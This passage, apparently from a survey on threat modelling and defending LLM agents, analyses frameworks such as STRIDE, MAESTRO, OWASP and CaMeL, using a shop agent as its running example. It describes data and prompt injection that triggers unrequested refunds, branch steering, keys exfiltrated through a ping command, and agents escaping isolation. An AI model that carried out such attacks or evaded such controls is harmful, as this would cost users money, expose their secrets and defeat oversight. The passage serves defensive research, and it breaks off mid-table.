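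One of their rules can also lower an attack's score when the attacker gains more options. They divide an attack into ways to get in and an execution step, and give the execution step the complexity of most of the ways in. Suppose an attack has one easy way in and scores 7.5. If the attacker then finds two more ways in, both difficult, the score falls to 5.9, even though the attacker can still use the easy one. In a tie, the rule chooses the higher complexity, which the paper calls conservative although it makes the attack look harder. Scoring each complete route separately and using the highest score would avoid both problems.

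Neither study attacked a working assistant. The drop from 7.5 to 5.3 after hardening every entry point is calculated from assumptions about how each defence changes the CVSS values, and nobody has measured it. The first paper leaves validation by medical and security experts to future work. The studies show that engineers can apply STRIDE and attack trees to a system with a language model, but they don't validate the resulting threat lists or scores.

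### Extra categories and layers for agents

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoned context, subverted reasoning and unsafe tool calls. The new category should make analysts less likely to forget these attacks, but it overlaps with the old ones. For example, the false recall notice fits under A because of its method and under elevation of privilege because of its result. Two teams that count threats by category could therefore get different totals from the same list.

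ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Several image-reading models each examine a diagram of the system, and a language model merges their answers. The researchers trained the image-reading models on part of a set of about 1,200 software-generated examples. The paper's evidence consists of training curves and sample outputs. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram. Afterwards, it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool calls. The paper calls the platform accurate but doesn't report what share of the threats it identified were correct or how many it missed. Bandara and colleagues also acknowledge signs of overfitting, meaning a model may have learned peculiarities of its training examples.

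The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, took a different approach in MAESTRO (2025), which divides an agent system into seven layers. For our shop, they would be roughly:

1. foundation models: the language model
2. data operations: the catalogue and the memory
3. agent frameworks: the program that runs the loop and calls the tools
4. deployment and infrastructure: the servers
5. evaluation and observability: the logs and monitoring
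6. security and compliance, which applies to all the other layers
7. agent ecosystem: the customers, the sellers and the courier's returns agent

In MAESTRO, analysts look for threats within each layer and threats that cross layers. The false recall notice crosses layers. It starts with a seller in the ecosystem, passes through the catalogue and the model, and ends in a tool call, so an analyst who gave each layer to a different specialist could easily miss it. The layers are a sensible checklist, but MAESTRO's original presentation includes no test of whether analysts find more threats with MAESTRO than with STRIDE alone.

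### Shared catalogues of attacks

Teams can look up attacks on AI systems in ATLAS, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, instead of thinking of every one themselves. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) describes ATLAS as having 58 attack techniques under 14 tactics, which are the attacker's intermediate aims, such as getting initial access. ATLAS has grown since.

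MITRE also releases ATLAS as a data file, in which indirect prompt injection has the identifier `AML.T0051.001`. If every test scenario lists the identifiers of its techniques, a program can confirm that the identifiers exist and find techniques that no scenario covers. ATLAS covers attackers' access and knowledge only a little, by distinguishing an attacker who can only query a model from one who has the whole model. It has no standard way to state a budget or a success test, because it describes attacks in general rather than a particular attacker.

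OWASP maintains two lists of ten major risks, one for applications that use language models and one for agents. According to the software vendor Respan, the first applies when the model is only a component of an application, and the second when it acts through tools and memory. The shop's agent falls under the second, though OWASP advises people to read both. The agent list, published in December 2025, includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privilege. The false recall notice arguably involves all three, so a tester wouldn't learn much about the attack from an OWASP label alone.

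The OWASP labels also change between editions. LLM02 meant insecure output handling in the edition that Jedrzejewski and colleagues used, but it means disclosure of sensitive information in the August 2026 edition. A program that compares test files by these labels therefore needs the edition's year as well as the label's number.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The separate persistence phase is useful for agents with memory, because a tester who stopped after the first successful exploit would never see the planted note affect later customers. The manual also emphasises reproducible findings, but two teams could go through all eight phases against the same shop, one as a seller and the other as a member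 of staff, and get largely unrelated results.

### Threat models as code

Some engineers write their diagrams as code or data so that software can analyse them again whenever the system changes. In pytm, a Python library, part of the shop's diagram might be:

```
seller = Actor("Seller")
seller.inBoundary = Boundary("Sellers")
catalogue = Datastore("Catalogue")
catalogue.inBoundary = Boundary("Shop")
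edit = Dataflow(seller, catalogue, "Edit own description")
```

The library comes with a list of threats, each with a condition that a program can evaluate, such as whether a process fails to check its input. It reports every threat whose condition is true. Threagile does something similar with a YAML file and its own risk rules. Open Threat Model is a format for moving threat models between tools. CycloneDX is mainly a format for listing a product's components, but it can also record which services exchange data across a trust boundary.

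All four describe the system in much more detail than the attacker:

| Format | Attacker's access | Attacker's knowledge | Budget | Success test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pytm | Inferred from actors, flows and boundaries | Sometimes in a threat's prerequisites, as text | No field | No field |
| Threagile | Inferred from communication links and trust boundaries | No field | No field | No field |
| Open Threat Model | Inferred from data flows and trust zones | No field | No field | No field |
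| CycloneDX 1.6 | Inferred from services and a trust-boundary flag | No field | No field | No field |

A team could put the missing details into a description or a custom attribute, but other teams' software couldn't interpret them. These formats are still useful to testers because they describe the system's structure. The shop could keep its diagram in pytm and its attacker in a separate file. A program could then check each entry in `can_write` against the diagram and flag any new flow, such as one for product photos, that the attacker file doesn't mention.

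### ThreatForest's fixed sentence

Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services put the attacker back into the description. Their system reads an application's source code and uses language models to write threats, attack trees and mitigations. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, require every threat to be a single sentence with five slots in a fixed order: the actor, its access or knowledge, the action it can take, the immediate impact and the final consequence. For the kettle seller, this becomes: *A seller with write access to its own listing can tell the agent to refund a rival's orders, which leads to refunds that nobody requested, resulting in lost money for the shop and lost sales for the rival.*

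A program that uses no language model then checks that each threat has the required fields and names real components of the application. Other programs check that the steps of each attack tree connect properly and that every mitigation refers to an existing technique. Leo and colleagues say that these programs catch only structural errors. A sentence about a seller with access to the payment system would pass, because both exist. The pattern also puts access and knowledge in a single free-text slot, so a program can't compare them with what sellers can actually do. Splitting the slot and taking the entries from a table of roles would make that check possible. The pattern has no slot for a budget or a success test.

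Leo and colleagues ran the system on seven sample cloud applications, including a chatbot. The system produced exactly 12 threats for each, which probably reflects its design more than the applications. For the chatbot, it produced only nine attack trees, although the design calls for one per threat. A program could easily catch this mismatch by comparing the two counts.

A panel of language models scored the output from 0 to 1, and another model could lower the scores. Threats averaged 0.63 and attack trees 0.64. When the researchers replaced the whole system with a single request to the same model, the threats scored 0.71 and the trees 0.59. The full system produced far more material, averaging 240 attack steps per application compared with 87 for the single request. But the panel had no independent list of real threats, so its scores don't show whether the extra steps include attacks that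 the shorter output missed.

ThreatForest also calculates the probability that an attacker succeeds at each step. This probability depends partly on how closely the step's wording matches a technique in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks. The panel considered only 29% of these matches defensible. The probabilities may help to sort a long list, but they cannot replace a measured ASR.

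### How many threats analysts miss

The best data on STRIDE's reliability come from students analysing ordinary software. Scandariato and colleagues gave ten teams, 41 students in all, the design of a newspaper's digital publishing system. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the teams found only 36% of the threats that applied. Another four teams analysed a version with login and access controls and did slightly worse, at 76% and 31%. The students didn't seem to realise how much they had missed, and teams that spent longer didn't find more correct threats.

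The teams also varied widely, reporting between 8 and 53 correct threats, partly because they could choose which part of the system to analyse. But even the three teams that chose the same part, the one for readers and advertisers, found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats and missed 45, 22 and 2 respectively.

Scandariato and colleagues call this a descriptive study rather than a controlled experiment, and experienced engineers might well do better. But the study may underestimate how many threats teams would miss in new kinds of systems, because the researchers counted a threat as missed only if it was in STRIDE's published catalogue. They would not have counted a failure to spot prompt injection, for example, which the catalogue would not have included at the time.

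Choosing a different version of STRIDE may not solve the problem. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction, using 45 students. It found no significant difference in how many threats were correct or how quickly the students found them, but a test of whether the two versions were equivalent was also inconclusive. The replication didn't measure missed threats, for which the original experiment had found a significant difference.

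The timing of risk assessment may matter more. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports an industrial case study comparing STRIDE, which assesses risk at the end, with a technique that assesses it first. Participants who assessed risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and described the attacks in more detail. STRIDE users found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished earlier. In a case study, the difference could easily come from the participants rather than the technique. But for a tester who needs a few realistic attackers, detailed attack scenarios are probably more valuable than a longer list of threats.

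### Tests built on one team's list

If the shop's engineers missed as many threats as these students, a low ASR in all their tests would give them no information about most of the threats to the shop. They might have missed fewer attackers than threats, because one attacker can be responsible for several threats. A test against a seller may also reveal threats that nobody listed, especially if the attacker is free to search for its own attacks.

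Including impossible attacks in a test also distorts the results. Suppose a team writes 100 scenarios, 20 of which describe attacks that can't happen, and attacks succeed in 24 of the other 80. The attack success rate for possible attacks is 30%, but the team will report 24%. Checking whether the attacker could reach its goal would remove some of the impossible scenarios.

A second team is an obvious remedy. If each team finds 36% of the threats and their omissions are independent, together they will find

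1 − (1 − 0.36)² ≈ 59%

In practice, the figure would probably be lower because some threats are hard for everyone to think of. The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of what is still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ correct threats, with m in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

If two teams list 12 and 10 threats, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four are missing. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same threats, which is likely if they start from the same OWASP list. The shared list increases the overlap and makes the combined result look more complete than it is. The second team should work without the first team's list, and preferably with a different catalogue.

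The teams also need to write down their assumptions. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, note that analysts in practice leave them implicit. In Scandariato and colleagues' study, one team assumed that the system had unlimited storage, which ruled out some denial-of-service threats, while another assumed that it shared its storage with other systems, which added disclosure threats. Both assumptions were allowed and changed the list of correct answers. In our shop, the threat to the customer's address exists only if sellers can see search terms. An engineer who assumes that they can't will never write that test. If the shop later starts sharing search terms with sellers, nobody will know that the old results no longer cover the shop unless the assumption was written down.

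## Security-engineering assumptions that fail for language-model agents

The shop's engineers could list all their assumptions about sellers and search terms and still omit those they absorbed when they trained as engineers. Security engineers ordinarily assume that a program keeps instructions separate from data, that trust boundaries stay where the designer drew them, and that a component behaves as its interface specifies. They also assume that a caller's identity is enough to establish what the caller may do, and that the component under test isn't itself an attacker. A language model with tools undermines all five assumptions, though engineers can partly restore them by changing the software around the model.

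### Instructions and data in one context

Modern processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so data that an attacker sends to a program can't run directly as code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that language models have no reliable equivalent. A shop's refund rules, a customer's question and a seller's product description all reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model has to infer which parts are instructions to follow. Developers can train it to give less authority to text marked as data, but this only makes it less likely to follow instructions in that text. A strict ban on following instructions in data would also stop an agent from following a tool's documentation.

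Even with perfect separation, the seller could still attack by putting a false fact in the listing, such as "recall status: active", instead of an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compared the two methods on AgentDojo. Injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, even with no defence. False data succeeded in 22.2% to 50.0% of cases against every defence except the strictest version of CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

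### Trust boundaries that move during a run

A conventional program's code fixes its data flows, so an engineer can diagram them once. The shop's agent chooses its tools and sources as it runs. If a customer asks about a late parcel, no seller's text enters the context in which the agent can call the refund tool. If she asks it to compare two kettles and it also looks up her order, that context contains both the seller's text and her order number. The design diagram shows that this could happen, but not whether it has happened in a given conversation.

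An agent's permissions have to depend on its task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in one comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which requires different permissions. By now the agent's context contains text from strangers, which could influence the choice of new permissions. Clearing the context would be safe, but the agent would lose its work.

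A good reply is to let the rules depend on what the agent has already done. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent that may send messages outside the company until it reads something confidential. The shop could use a similar rule:

`after the agent reads any listing, issue_refund requires the customer's confirmation`

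A program can check this rule against a log if the log records the order of events. But rules written in advance don't suit every task. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a tool call that fails because the service has moved to a new address. To finish the job, the agent has to change its plan in response to an error message from outside, and nobody can list all such errors beforehand.

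### Different results from the same input

Threat analysts usually ask whether an attack is possible. Attacks on a language model that reads a seller's text almost always are, so it is more useful to ask how often they work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran each of their attacks on a banking agent three times. In one attack, the user asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a text file, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. With GPT-5.2 as the model, the attack succeeded in two of the three runs, so a tester who ran it only once could easily have seen it fail.

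Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine memory protection that works only some of the time. An attacker would keep trying until it failed. Making a language model always choose its most likely output doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker can change the wording of the input instead.

A defence can be sound even if it has a small chance of failing. Cryptographers accept a tiny chance that an attacker guesses a key because they have a mathematical argument that the chance stays tiny whatever the attacker does. Nobody has such an argument for a language model, so a measured attack success rate (ASR) applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried. The best response is to repeat the runs and have a deterministic program check any action that could do serious harm.

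### Valid credentials and a stranger's words

The confused-deputy problem is much older than language models. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case, in which a compiler had permission to write its usage statistics in a protected directory that also held a billing file. A user with no right to touch the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler overwrote the file because the system checked only the compiler's permission, not the user's.

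When the shop's agent acts on the false recall notice, the payment system likewise receives a valid call from a program with permission to issue refunds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three ways agents differ from the compiler. The malicious request is hidden in content, the decision to act on it is probabilistic, and authority is spread across people, companies and other agents. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message in the inbox contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent's credentials are valid, so the payment goes through.

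Tallam proposes applying the subset rule for delegated permissions to the whole chain, starting with the user. This would stop the invoice payment, because the user delegated no authority to pay. It would also prevent the disclosure in an example from Siu and colleagues, in which an employee without access to the salary database asks an agent that has access to show everyone's pay.

However, the rule doesn't stop the false recall. The chain runs from the customer to the agent and doesn't include the seller. The customer may claim a refund on her own order and the agent may issue one, so the rule allows the refund even though she never asked for it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an authorised agent put to an unintended use, which describes this case. The payment system could catch the false recall only if it had evidence of what she wanted, such as a confirmation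 that doesn't pass through the agent.

### The agent as a possible attacker

Testers normally assume that only an outsider wants the attack to succeed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) drops this assumption. It makes no claim about the model's goals and treats a forbidden action the same way whether it results from an injection, a mistake or the model's own objectives. In a threat-model file, this adds a second attacker, the agent itself, which can use all its tools and knows the system prompt and everything else in the context. Its goal may be unknown, so testers have to state which outcomes are unacceptable instead of naming one that the attacker wants. A low ASR for the kettle seller is no evidence about this attacker, because the seller can only influence the agent through a listing.

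### The systems-security reply

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by largely the same group as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, concludes that engineers should treat the model as untrusted. Operating systems have run untrusted programs for decades. They rely on a trusted computing base, the part of the system that has to work correctly for the rest to be safe. It includes a reference monitor, which allows or refuses each action according to a written policy. The paper recommends five classical principles, which would apply to the shop roughly as follows:

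- **Least privilege:** an agent that is comparing kettles has no access to the refund tool.
- **Complete mediation:** every refund passes through the monitor, whichever tool requests it.
- **Tamper resistance:** neither the agent nor a seller can change the monitor's rules.
- **Secure information flow:** a customer's address can't end up anywhere that a seller can read it.
- **Human weak link:** the design allows for customers and staff who approve requests without reading them.

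The evidence is eleven real attacks on agents, all of which the paper classes as failures of information flow. In one, the coding agent Claude Code required a person's approval for many commands that could contact unknown computers, but not for `ping`. Instructions hidden in a file got Claude Code to put secret keys into the address that `ping` looked up. The diagnosis is convincing but made in hindsight, and the researchers didn't build the missing controls or show that the products would still have been useful with them.

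The paper answers two objections. The first is that better-trained models will be enough. The paper replies that requests in ordinary language are ambiguous and a model's behaviour varies, whereas a monitor checks each action independently. The second is that a capable agent will escape any confinement, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The paper replies that the isolation in that case was incomplete and violated several of the principles. That is a fair account of the incident, but hardly any incident could count as evidence against a position that attributes every failure to poor implementation. The paper acknowledges that complete isolation is difficult to build.

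Its best argument is that tightening a policy never allows something previously forbidden, as with David and colleagues' contracts, whereas retraining a model might stop one attack and make another easier.

Somebody still has to write the policy, and a program can't enforce a rule such as "don't share sensitive data" until someone defines "sensitive". If the agent's own model writes the policy, the agent can become vulnerable to attack again. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested three defences in which the model writes the policy or plan that a program then enforces. Attacks got through the three defences on 14, 13 and 11 of 15 open-weight models, most of them small.

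### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. A privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the customer who wants a comparison, the program might be:

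```
listings = search_catalogue("the two kettles")
comparison = quarantined_model("Compare these", listings)
reply(comparison)
```

The privileged model finishes writing this program before any listing is opened, and the program contains no refund step. The false recall notice can still mislead the quarantined model, but that changes only the text stored in `comparison`.

The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy (a short Python function) checks these records and allows or blocks the call. For example, it could block a refund if the order number came from a seller's listing.

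CaMeL restores the separation of instructions from data by enforcing it outside the model. It also keeps the trust boundaries fixed during a task, because the program specifies in advance which data can reach which tool. As *SoK* (2026) notes, CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and the policies are correct. Its threat model therefore excludes a customer who tries to cheat the shop.

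### The cost in completed tasks

Planning before reading anything makes some tasks impossible, and the policies then block others. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed with no attack under way:

| Study and tasks | Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, AgentDojo tasks shared among several agents | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | – |
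| Peters-Gill and colleagues, industrial equipment tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | – |
| Garby and colleagues, AgentDojo banking | GPT-5.2 | – | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, all of AgentDojo | Average of 15 open-weight models | 59.4% | – | 24.9% |

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the failures in their tests to plans that couldn't adapt to what a tool returned. They expect the performance loss to shrink as models improve, but their results only partly support this, since Fable 5 lost 21.4 points on the industrial tasks, more than the much older GPT-4.1 (16.9). Weak models can also fail to produce a working program at all, as one did in 68% of runs in Xu and colleagues' tests.

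AgentDojo probably understates how much a fixed plan limits an agent, because few of its tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (2026) counts 6 such tasks out of 97. *Trident* (2026) counts 20 under a broader definition, which covers tasks that depend on data the agent reads while working. In the benchmark that *Trident* introduces, 43 of 45 tasks meet this definition.

The kind of tool matters too. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), researchers had applied such designs only to small sets of actions with known effects. The shop's four tools fit that description, but a web browser doesn't, because a click can do almost anything. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5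 on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without CaMeL.

### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

The customer may still read in her comparison that the rival's kettle is under recall, which may be all the seller wanted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL explicitly doesn't try to prevent misleading text.

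The seller can also exploit a choice already in the plan. Suppose the customer writes, "Refund my kettle if it has been recalled." The program must include a refund that depends on what the quarantined model finds, so a false recall notice can trigger it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. CaMeL's strict mode can block it by treating everything inside the branch as influenced by the seller. In the tests with false data, 23.1% of attacks succeeded under CaMeL's normal policies and none succeeded in strict mode. But a strict policy would also block the refund when the recall was genuine, unless somebody approved an exception.

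No rule about sources can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the payment file, because both come from the same place. Garby and colleagues built an agent with proven rules for tracking information, and its only two failures in 1,296 attacked runs came from the forged file. When they removed the agent's ability to approve exceptions, the attack failed, but the number of ordinary tasks completed with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 36 to 30 out of 48. The usual compromise is to ask the user to approve each exception, but people who see many such requests may stop reading them.

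Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's tracking also misses some leaks. The interpreter marks a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable stays marked as public, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false.

Their analysis also shows why an overall ASR can make such a design look more secure than it is. In 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attack needs a tool call that an uncompromised plan for the user's task would never contain. Only the other 47 test the policies, so testers should report the two groups separately.

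### Successors to CaMeL

Protecting each agent separately doesn't fully protect a group of them. Suppose the shop's support agent and the courier's returns agent both use CaMeL. The support agent's program copies a seller's text into a message to the returns agent, whose privileged model treats the message as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so the benchmark shows no security benefit for that model, only a further drop in task completion, to 66.0%. The protection might still help against a stronger attacker.

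Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the program before any tool runs. It turns the program into a finite model and gives it to a model checker along with rules such as:

`AG(call_issue_refund -> !order_tainted)`

AG means "in every state on every path", so this rule forbids any refund whose order number came from an untrusted source. If the check fails, the privileged model receives the counterexample and tries to repair its plan. The formal models of agent protocols had to let the language model do anything, which caused many false alarms. CaMeLoT's checker explores only what one written plan could do, but some false alarms remain because CaMeLoT simplifies loops.

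In Xu and colleagues' CapLite, a program, not the model, derives the policy from the tools' descriptions, and the agent must commit to every change it will make before it reads any results. A refund can go through only if the order number appears in the customer's own request or she confirms it, so a customer who wrote "refund my broken kettle" would have to confirm the number first. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite, compared with 20 against CaMeL. But under attack, agents completed only 29.0% of their tasks with CapLite and 27.2% with CaMeL, compared with 50.2% with no defence.

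### Which assumptions survive

Whether an assumption holds depends on which part of the system it concerns:

| Assumption | For the language model | For the system around it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions are separate from data | Fails outright | Engineers can restore it for the choice of actions, but not for the truth of the data |
| Trust boundaries are fixed at design time | Weakens: the model's choices change the data flows | Can hold for one task if the plan doesn't depend on untrusted data |
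| A component does what its interface says | Fails outright | Survives for ordinary software such as the payment system |
| Identity shows authority | Weakens: valid credentials don't show whose wishes the agent is following | Survives as a necessary check, but not a sufficient one |
| The component isn't an adversary | Testers can't take it for granted | Survives only for the trusted computing base |

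## What fixed attacker models did for earlier security evaluations

In other fields, evaluators have compared defences by testing them all against the same attacker. Researchers who study image classifiers define that attacker with a formula. Certification bodies rate attacks on products such as smartcards with a points system, and MITRE tests intrusion-detection software by replaying the behaviour of known criminal groups. All three schemes have run for enough years to show what fixing the attacker achieves and how people get around it.

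### An attacker defined by a formula

An image classifier sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" or "ship". The attacker takes a picture x and changes it slightly to x′, so that the classifier gets it wrong while a person still sees the same thing. The threat model limits the size of the change:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size. The most common one, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value in the picture:

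‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

A digital picture stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every number by up to 8.

A program can check this limit exactly by subtracting one picture from the other and finding the largest difference. It needs only the two pictures, not the attacker's code. Checking whether the attack worked is just as simple, since the program only has to compare the classifier's answer with the correct label. A defence's score is its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly under every permitted change.

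The score is much harder to compute. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that finding the exact robust accuracy is generally intractable. Testers therefore run the best attacks they have and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. A weak attack makes the defence look better than it is, even if every picture stays within the limit.

An exact limit on how much an attack may change a picture helped expose a mistake in a 2024 evaluation. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence that combines a classifier's judgments of noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions. The paper's first version reported robust accuracy near zero. Fort, one of the defence's designers, then measured the altered pictures and found changes larger than the limit of 8/255. *A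 Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit to the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255.

With the error fixed, the defence still did badly, with 11% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final pictures and evaluating them with a separate script. This conformance check works even when the attack's own code is wrong.

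### Defences that failed within their own limits

Most early defences failed without any such error. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 defences that three follow-up papers had shown to be weaker than reported. A common cause was gradient masking. Many attacks follow the gradient to increase the classifier's error. Some defences made the gradient useless without removing the errors, so standard attacks failed while better ones still succeeded.

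*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out rules for evaluating defences. Every defence should come with a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise nobody can say what result would prove its claims wrong. The rules also apply to people who attack a defence. If its designers claim security against changes of up to 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), an attack that exceeds this limit does not break the defence, though it may be worth publishing.

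Carlini and colleagues also want testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't extract it by querying the system. By this standard, the shop shouldn't rely on a secret system prompt, since a customer might get the agent to repeat it.

They mainly called for adaptive attacks designed for each defence, a call researchers later had to repeat for agents. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that even papers that tried to follow this advice could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for every new defence.

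### How AutoAttack made a ranking possible

Croce and Hein's solution, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two follow the gradient, set their step sizes automatically, and move the picture back inside the limit whenever a change exceeds it. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and doesn't use the gradient, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. A picture counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

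Croce and Hein tested 49 published deterministic models, each against an attacker with a stated limit. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. One defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defences. Each leaderboard fixes the set of images, the norm and ε, and the organisers run the attack themselves. They exclude classifiers that use randomness, have no usable gradient or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because standard attacks often fail on these even when the defence is no stronger. A separate column records the lowest robust accuracy found with any permitted attack.

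AutoAttack also warns when its result may be too favourable. Square Attack has less information than the gradient-based attacks, so if it does noticeably better, something is probably interfering with them. This happened with a model whose designers had reported 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced the figure to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues got it down to 7.4% by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

In 2021, the top model on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the most robust of the 98 models on the same leaderboard. Both figures use ε = 8/255 and nearly the same attack, so they can be meaningfully compared, which is true of few pairs of results in agent security.

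The ranking doesn't show how much less accurate robust models are than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. The leading model classifies 93.6% of these pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Bunzel complains that papers on robustness rarely make this comparison. Similarly, some papers on agent defences don't report how many tasks the agent still completes.

A fixed attack can also lead designers to defend against that attack alone, even unintentionally. The defence that Zhang and colleagues reduced to 11% had scored 62% under AutoAttack. RobustBench's rules would have excluded it because it adds random noise to its input, but its designers still used the AutoAttack result as evidence. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defences. It also cites a study of 16 models under nine types of attack at 20 strengths,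 in which the worst-case results were below random guessing. A high rank for one norm and one ε is therefore weak evidence of robustness against other attackers.

### Real attackers don't obey the norm

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture to fool copyright filters, and their viewers put up with it. Spammers create pictures from scratch, so there is no original to measure a change against.

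The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change. But when Fort showed a lecture audience two pictures altered within the 8/255 limit, most people agreed with the classifier's "wrong" answers, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. This is weak evidence, since the audience saw only two pictures and had a short list of possible answers, but it suggests that some attacks recorded as successes didn't cause errors.

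The assumption about the attacker's knowledge has drawn similar criticism. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that a collaboration between researchers and industry could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients. Successful attackers may go unnoticed, but most have easier methods.

Supporters of the norm largely accept these points. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls the norm-bounded attacker a "toy game" for basic research. Carlini and colleagues call it "highly limited", but argue that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. That is a good reason to take failures seriously, but not a reason to trust a classifier that passes. The formula made results comparable by setting aside whether anybody would attack that way.

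### Points for an attacker's effort

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards. Accredited laboratories test each product, and a certification body reviews their work. *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (Persson, 2024) quotes the standard's aim of "comparability between the results of independent security evaluations".

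The standard has no formula for what an attacker may do. Evaluators instead look for attacks that work and rate the effort each one takes, which they call its attack potential. They give points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to reach it, and equipment. Suppose two laboratories find the same attack on a payment terminal and rate it with the general scale from version 3.1 of the evaluation method:

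| Factor | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to two weeks: 2 |
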